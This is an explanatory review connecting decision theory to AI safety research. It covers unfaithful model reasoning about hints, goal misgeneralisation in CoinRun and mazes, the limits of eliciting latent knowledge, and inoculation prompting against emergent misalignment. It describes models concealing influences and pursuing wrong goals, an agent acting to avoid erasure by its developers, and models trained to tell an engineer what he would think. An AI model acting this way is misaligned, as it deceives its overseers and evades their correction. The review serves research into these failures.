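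Models explain their choices less accurately when they are influenced by something they would not normally count as a reason. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into prompts. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

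If a hint like this depended on a hidden fact, the model's choice would still be evidence about that fact even after the model had listed all its reasons.

Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict whether they would change an answer when someone asked "Are you sure?". After training, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline. But GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama did no better than an outside observer.

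A model may also settle on an act before stating it in its written reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move immediately, much as Bareinboim and colleagues proposed to interrupt gamblers. The forced choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could also identify when the model committed to a move in writing, the forced choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

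However, the reasoning affected the choice rather than only justifying it afterwards. When Okcu and colleagues replaced it with text from a different decision, the forced choice followed the new text. An agent that reads its own reasoning can therefore learn what it is inclined to do, but perhaps several hundred words later than an experimenter could.

In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved in that direction anyway. Armendt's third premise concerns this kind of slip.

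### Comparison with the craving example

In the lesion example, an agent that read its own craving with 95% accuracy would still abstain after a reading of "craving", while one with 99% accuracy would smoke. The measured figures are all well below both levels, ranging from about 49% for the trained models' self-predictions to 74.5% for changed answers.

The comparison is only illustrative, because the tests measure different things. Guessing whether a craving is present would be right half the time, but the second letter of a word could be any of 26, so an accuracy of 49% may reflect a good deal of self-knowledge. In most of the tests, the models also couldn't reason in writing, as an agent facing a real decision could. Many of the models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, since the two most capable models in Lindsey's tests did best. The required accuracy in the lesion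 example also depends on the stakes and on how common the craving is.

A single accuracy figure can also be misleading. Suppose an agent noticed cravings the way Claude Opus 4.1 noticed planted thoughts, detecting one in five and never reporting one that was not there. Among the 2,000 people in the example, it would be right 78% of the time, which is below every threshold calculated earlier. But every reading of "craving" would be correct, so EDT would recommend smoking to the 110 people who got one. Among the other 1,890, the cancer risk would be 26.4% for those who smoked and 7.4% for those who abstained, so EDT would recommend abstaining to all of them, including the 440 with an undetected craving.

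These errors affect the agent's choice only if it treats its own act as evidence. That depends on how models reason about such problems.

### What models say about Newcomb's problem

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar ones. The set is now called DTBench, and the research organisation Epoch AI reports results on it. Its 407 capability questions, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, have correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on them. Another 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box or two, and have no agreed answer.

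The two kinds of question measure separately whether a model understands a theory and whether it favours it, but the results were correlated. The 2024 paper found that models with higher capability scores were also more likely to favour taking one box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

This does not show that better reasoning leads to EDT. Capable models may have learned more from online writers who favour taking one box, or developers may have rewarded answers that sound cooperative. A model can also agree with EDT on these questions without accepting it, since functional decision theory recommends taking one box too. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were asked which theory is correct, each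 model preferred functional decision theory in all 100 trials.

An informal test from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, gave seven leading models Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. All seven took one box. Six said they would smoke, though Kimi K2.5 was not confident. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer about smoking. Ahmed also favors one-boxing and smoking, and functional decision theory supports both.

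The test then reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek V3.2 calculated that, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010, and it switched to taking both. Grok 4 got the same figures but still took one box. EDT recommends switching here, so DeepSeek was applying it consistently, although the post suggests that models that switched were not reasoning from principle. The post relied on only a few conversations with each model, and small changes in wording affected how confident the models were.

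Models do not always get lesion-like cases right. Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. One was a disguised version of the lesion problem. The model chose the equivalent of abstaining, although EDT with the tickle defence recommends the equivalent of smoking.

### What models do against a similar player

A model that says it would take one box may still behave differently when it has to choose in a game. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, where staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing as defecting. They told each model how similar the other player was to it on a scale from 0% to 100%. A high score makes the model's choice evidence about the other player's choice, even though the model cannot influence what the other player does.

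When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, the models differed widely:

| Models | Behaviour as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, always cooperate at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, never at 100% |
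| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, with slightly more cooperation at high scores |

The six models in the first row behaved roughly as EDT recommends, and GPT 5.4 mini behaved roughly as CDT recommends. In their written reasoning, models mostly gave self-interest as their motive for cooperating. At high scores, they more often wrote that similar players would choose alike. Written reasons can be misleading, but the researchers varied the score themselves and the models' choices changed with it, so the score clearly affected them.

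The models' responses depended surprisingly little on what the score measured, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated the other model as highly similar to them. An agent that follows EDT needs to know how closely its choice is correlated with the other agent's, and these models seem to assume a correlation too readily.

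Training can change both what a model does in such games and what it says about them. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating if the players' choices match more than 75% of the time.

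The model attempted each game 16 times, and the researchers scored each attempt by its choice's average payoff against the other 15. Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator averages −0.07 against seven cooperators and eight defectors, while each defector averages 1.07 against eight cooperators and seven defectors. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though every attempt would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected. Bell and colleagues' learners ended up taking both boxes for a similar reason.

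After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from the EDT option to the CDT option and only 2 changed the other way. The experiment used games designed to produce this effect efficiently, so it does not show how much ordinary training shifts a model's views.

The change also depended on how the researchers asked. Before training, Kimi never answered that cooperating with a copy of itself was irrational, but after training it did so in 18 of 20 trials. When they asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where one-boxing is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in this game, Kimi still answered no every time.

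## Does any of this explain agents that learn the wrong goal?

Training can change which decision theory a language model favours. It can also leave a skilled agent with a goal its designers never intended, through goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, where developers give a system an imperfect version of the goal they have in mind. A misgeneralising agent may have received the correct reward throughout its training.

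Learning the wrong goal depends on a spurious correlation in the training situations, so the error has a similar origin to the smoking lesion problem. However, most fixes for one problem don't help with the other.

### A maze with two kinds of floor

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) studied two agents in a T-shaped maze. A pill at the end of one arm gives a reward, and the floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where one type of floor always went with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. Agent B trained in mazes with all four combinations of floor type and pill location.

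Both agents nearly always collect the pill in mazes like A's, so watching them there does not reveal what guides them. The researchers therefore started each run with one of A's two training mazes and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. In a second test, they set the floor at random instead. They based their estimates on 1,000 runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
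| Goes right when the pill happens to be on the right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Goes left when the researchers put the pill on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes right when the researchers put the pill on the right | 47.3% | 99.6% |
| Goes to the side that matched the floor in training, when the researchers set the floor (one figure per floor type) | 99.6%, 98.7% | 51.5%, 49.7% |

Agent A follows the floor, and agent B follows the pill. The 53.6% comes from back-door adjustment over the two floors. On the floor that went with the left arm, agent A almost always goes left, and on the other it almost never does. Each floor appears in about half of the mazes, so the formula gives roughly:

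P(goes left | do(pill on left)) ≈ 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50%

The confounder is the rule the designers used to build the mazes, which determined both the floor and the pill's position. Déletang and colleagues point out that moving the pill exposes the problem, but that finding out what the agent follows instead can be much harder. An analyst who hadn't considered the floor would learn only that agent A was right about half the time.

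### Running past the coin

The agent that runs past a coin comes from an experiment with the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

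They then trained further agents on levels where the coin was sometimes elsewhere. Moving it in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, and moving it more often helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze task, where a mouse looks for cheese, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until they spread the cheese over quite a large region. The amount of variation an agent needs evidently depends on the task.

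The raw success rate can hide the error, because an agent running to the right will bump into many coins by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

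Calling this a wrong goal requires ruling out incompetence. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed pattern of behaviour. They count an agent as misgeneralising if it earns little reward but its path still looks goal-directed. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and a 6.7% probability for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

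To find out which wrong goal the CoinRun agent had learned, the researchers also built levels where it could pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall. The agent's network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

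### Two different correlations

Philosophers writing about the tickle defence and researchers studying goal misgeneralisation seem to have worked separately, so the comparison of the two problems here is this report's own analysis.

In both problems, a common cause produces the correlation. A lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and a rule for building levels puts the coin and the end wall in the same place. Finding out which of the correlated things matters requires intervening, because the record alone doesn't show it.

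The interventions are different, however. The lesion problem involves a correlation between an act and a hidden fact, so it disappears if a coin toss decides who smokes. Suppose agent A had also chosen its arm by tossing a coin during training. On either floor, the arm that matched the floor would have paid every time and the other arm never. Those are the true results of its acts in those mazes, so conditional and interventional probabilities agree:

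P(reward | floor, arm) = P(reward | floor, do(arm))

Exploration therefore corrects the learner in the lesion case but leaves the correlation between floor and pill, which the designers can break only by moving the pill.

A learner misled by the lesion misjudges the value of an act. It scores smoking about 10 points below abstaining, although smoking is really 10 points better. Agent A misjudged nothing during training, because following the floor was as good a policy there as following the pill:

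| Policy | Success in A's training mazes | Success when the pill moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the pill | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the floor | 100% | 50% |

More training in the same mazes would not favour either policy. Which one the agent learns depends on how easily the network learns each. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. One of their agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. A simple rule is therefore unlikely to predict which feature agents will follow in every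 environment.

Decision theory does not explain why an agent learns the wrong goal either. EDT and CDT both take an agent's values as given, so an agent that values going right will go right under both.

The CoinRun agent's behaviour in training is equally consistent with wanting coins and falsely believing that they are always on the right. But the moved coin is on the screen as the agent runs past it, so the agent would have to keep this belief despite seeing the coin. Even if it did, its mistake would be about where coins are, not about what its own act reveals. That would be closer to the causal confusion of the imitator that braked when the dashboard light came on.

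### An agent that knows it wants to go right

Suppose the CoinRun agent knows exactly what it wants, which is to go right. Eells's argument about self-knowledge also applies here. Training gave the agent this desire, and once the agent knows it has the desire, it learns nothing more about its training history from running right.

The agent still runs past the coin because it has the wrong goal, even though it has complete self-knowledge and evaluates its acts correctly by its own standards. In the lesion problem, the craving is harmless in itself, because a person who enjoys smoking is better off smoking in that world. The tickle defence corrects the person's estimate of what will happen if they smoke but leaves their desires unchanged, so it would not correct the agent's goal in CoinRun.

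Self-knowledge might still help the designers if the agent told them what it wanted before they released it, but the agent would have to consult the right part of itself. A CoinRun agent that inferred its goal from its critic's estimates would report that it wanted to reach the wall, but it would then run through it.

### An agent unsure which goal it has

The tickle defence is relevant if an agent does not know which of two goals its training instilled. The agent's choices are then evidence about which goal it has, though they cannot affect that fact.

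Suppose training gave half of a group of agents the intended goal of collecting coins and the other half the wrong goal of going right. The developers have already inspected every network and will erase the agents with the wrong goal, whatever they do next. Like Demski's robots, each agent acts on its goal but cannot observe it. In a level where the coin is on the left, 90% of the agents with the wrong goal go right, as do 10% of the coin collectors. An agent that goes right therefore has a 90% chance of being erased, compared with 10% for one that fetches the coin.

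For an agent that values going right at +10 and erasure at −100, the scores are:

| | Run right | Fetch the coin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, own goal unknown | 10 − 90 = −80 | −10 |
| CDT, own goal unknown | 10 − 50 = −40 | −50 |
| Either theory, own goal known | 10 − 100 = −90 | −100 |

An EDT agent that does not know its goal fetches the coin. The developers would be pleased to see this, but the agent does it only to avoid bad news about itself. If it learns what its goal is, it runs right. The tickle defence works here just as Eells said it would, and it makes the agent's behaviour worse from the developers' point of view. (If all the agents reasoned like this, the correlation would weaken, as it did among the robots.)

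Self-knowledge is more useful if the agent wants to do what its designers intended and is unsure whether its inclinations match. Such an agent might notice that it feels inclined to run right, but in levels like those from its training it learns nothing from this, because both goals produce the same inclination there. If it gave each goal a 50% chance before, it should still do so. To learn which goal it has, it would have to work out what it would do if the coin were somewhere else.

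There would probably be stable preferences for it to discover. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with every pair of 24 objects, including shapes and a colour it had never seen in training. Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects. Yet when they gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing.

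Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even preferences for features that the second target lacked. An agent that knew only about its most recent training could therefore be wrong about its own goal. Language models can predict some of their own choices, but nobody seems to have tested whether an agent can use that ability to detect a misgeneralised goal.

An agent that doubted its inclinations could ask for help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work on agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to consult an expert. This depends on the agent already aiming to do what its designers intended. Training would have to instil that aim too, and that aim could misgeneralise in the same way.

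### Training on the levels that matter

The main proposal of Abdel Sadek and colleagues does not rely on the agent's self-knowledge. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the substitute goal performs badly on the intended one. An example is a maze where the cheese is not in its usual corner. If such levels are rare, ordinary training does little to correct the agent.

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, 1% of levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each distinguishing level, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best, and training may stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that misgeneralisation remains possible whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the shortfall allowed in training.

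Their alternative is minimax-regret training. A policy's regret in a level is how much less it earns there than the best policy would. An adversary, another part of the training program, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, so the adversary picks levels where the cheese is elsewhere. In the example, the agent's average regret on those levels could be as high as 1, and training would continue. They prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within a small margin of its minimum, the agent's return is also within that margin of the best possible return on any mix of levels from the same game.

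They compared the methods in three games, making between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels distinguishing:

| Game | Substitute goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys, even when there are too few chests to open | About 10% |

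In the first game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible score for each, worked in all three games at every nonzero percentage of distinguishing levels the researchers tried.

In practice, the best possible score is rarely known. When the same method estimated it from the highest score achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests game. Chests are scarce in that game's distinguishing levels and agents seldom score well by luck, so the method underestimated the best possible score and failed to detect the agent's regret.

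The adversary is also limited to levels it can reach. If none of the original levels was distinguishing, the method failed unless its edits could create one. The reward must also be correct in those rare levels, which the designers may never have thought about. But they do not have to guess the substitute goal in advance. In causal terms, the adversary searches for an intervention that would expose the agent's error. Déletang and colleagues made such an intervention by hand when they moved the pill.

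### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result for cases where no such intervention is available. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same best policies in every situation available for training. If the goals diverge badly in other situations, and the training procedure may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal there.

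The two goals call for the same behaviour during training, so an agent that pursues the second goal can be optimal throughout, and training does not rule it out.

The result shows only that misgeneralisation may happen. It assumes that training does not favour any perfectly performing agent over another, but the experiments with shape and colour show that real networks learn some features more easily than others. A designer who understood these biases well enough could perhaps use them to favour the intended goal. Minimax-regret training is consistent with the result, because it needs access to situations in which the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour.

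Friedl and colleagues mainly study whether developers can train an AI to answer questions honestly. In their example, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn either to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would think. These answers differ only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that if the engineer makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will learn to predict the engineer's verdict.

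This probably limits how much designers can learn by asking an agent about its goal. Friedl and colleagues discuss questions about the agent's environment, but questions about the agent itself seem to raise the same difficulty. Designers can reward a correct answer to "Do you want the coin?" only if they can check it. If they have never seen the agent in a level that separates the two goals, they cannot tell an honest answer from one they would merely like to hear.

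### Giving the model a reason

Inoculation prompting uses an explanation to change what a language model learns from a record. Two teams published papers about it in October 2025, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to arithmetic problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns to use both Spanish and capitals. But when every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after the instruction was removed, and still often used capitals.

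In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a spurious correlation like the one between floor and pill. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, on reviews selected so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. Ordinary training made the model less accurate on test reviews, where the correlation was reversed, because it had learned to give high scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance. When the training prompts told the model to score such reviews higher, it relied on this pattern much less once the instruction was removed. The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

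Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by "explaining away" the behaviour. Their examples include models that learn to write insecure code and then behave maliciously in other ways too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A small calculation, which is not in their paper, illustrates the idea. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assistant is malicious, that a malicious assistant always writes insecure code, and that a benign one does so 1% of the time. Then:

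P(malicious | insecure code) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 92%

If the assistant had instructions to write insecure code, and a benign assistant would follow them 95% of the time, the code says almost nothing about its character:

P(malicious | insecure code, instruction) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 10.5%

The instruction nearly screens off the code from the assistant's character. It works like an order to smoke rather than a craving, because it comes from outside and is enough to explain the act. A weak instruction does this less well. If a benign assistant followed it only 30% of the time, the probability of malice would be 27%. Wichers and colleagues similarly found that prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually prevented it better afterwards. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests.

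However, a network in training does not necessarily calculate anything like these probabilities. Training changes a model more when the model gave the training answer a low probability, so it changes the model less if the instruction already makes that answer probable. A member of one of the projects offered a different explanation in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about the method. The commenter suggested that the instruction makes the model behave even worse than it would in the training examples, so training on them does not strengthen the bad behaviour.

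Part of the apparent benefit may come from changing the prompt between training and testing, which the method always does (Riché and Warncke, 2026, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*). A model can associate everything it learns with the training prompt, whatever its content. In some of the paper's experiments, irrelevant prompts such as a fact about Venus or a made-up persona also suppressed the learned traits, sometimes including ones the researchers wanted to keep. When they trained with thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, the wanted traits mostly returned, but the unwanted ones often did too.

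The meaning of the prompt also seems to matter. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and that prompts describing the bad behaviour worked better than placebo prompts. But *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that the method rarely taught models to correct a user's false claim. Developers also have to know which behaviour to inoculate against, whereas minimax-regret training can find the problem without that knowledge.

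Inoculated training resembles screening off, but it still changes the model, and the unwanted behaviour can return. Noticing a craving changes only what a person believes about the lesion. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that together matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When later asked to use that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this in nine of ten models. But when the researchers used the instruction again in testing, those nine gave their name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

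Several of the models also claimed to be Hitler when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". This should have prevented the behaviour if the models had learned only that the original instruction explained it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for a variant of the method that teaches the model an invented word. Prompts resembling the training prompts raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 21% to between 38% and 51%, and negating the prompt often failed to prevent it.

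Researchers have found some ways to reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then asked it unrelated questions under the original instruction. Its answers were misaligned 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, harmless or opposite versions of the instruction no longer triggered any misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a more selective form of inoculation resulted in less of the unwanted behaviour in all 36 comparisons, though three of the differences could be due to chance.
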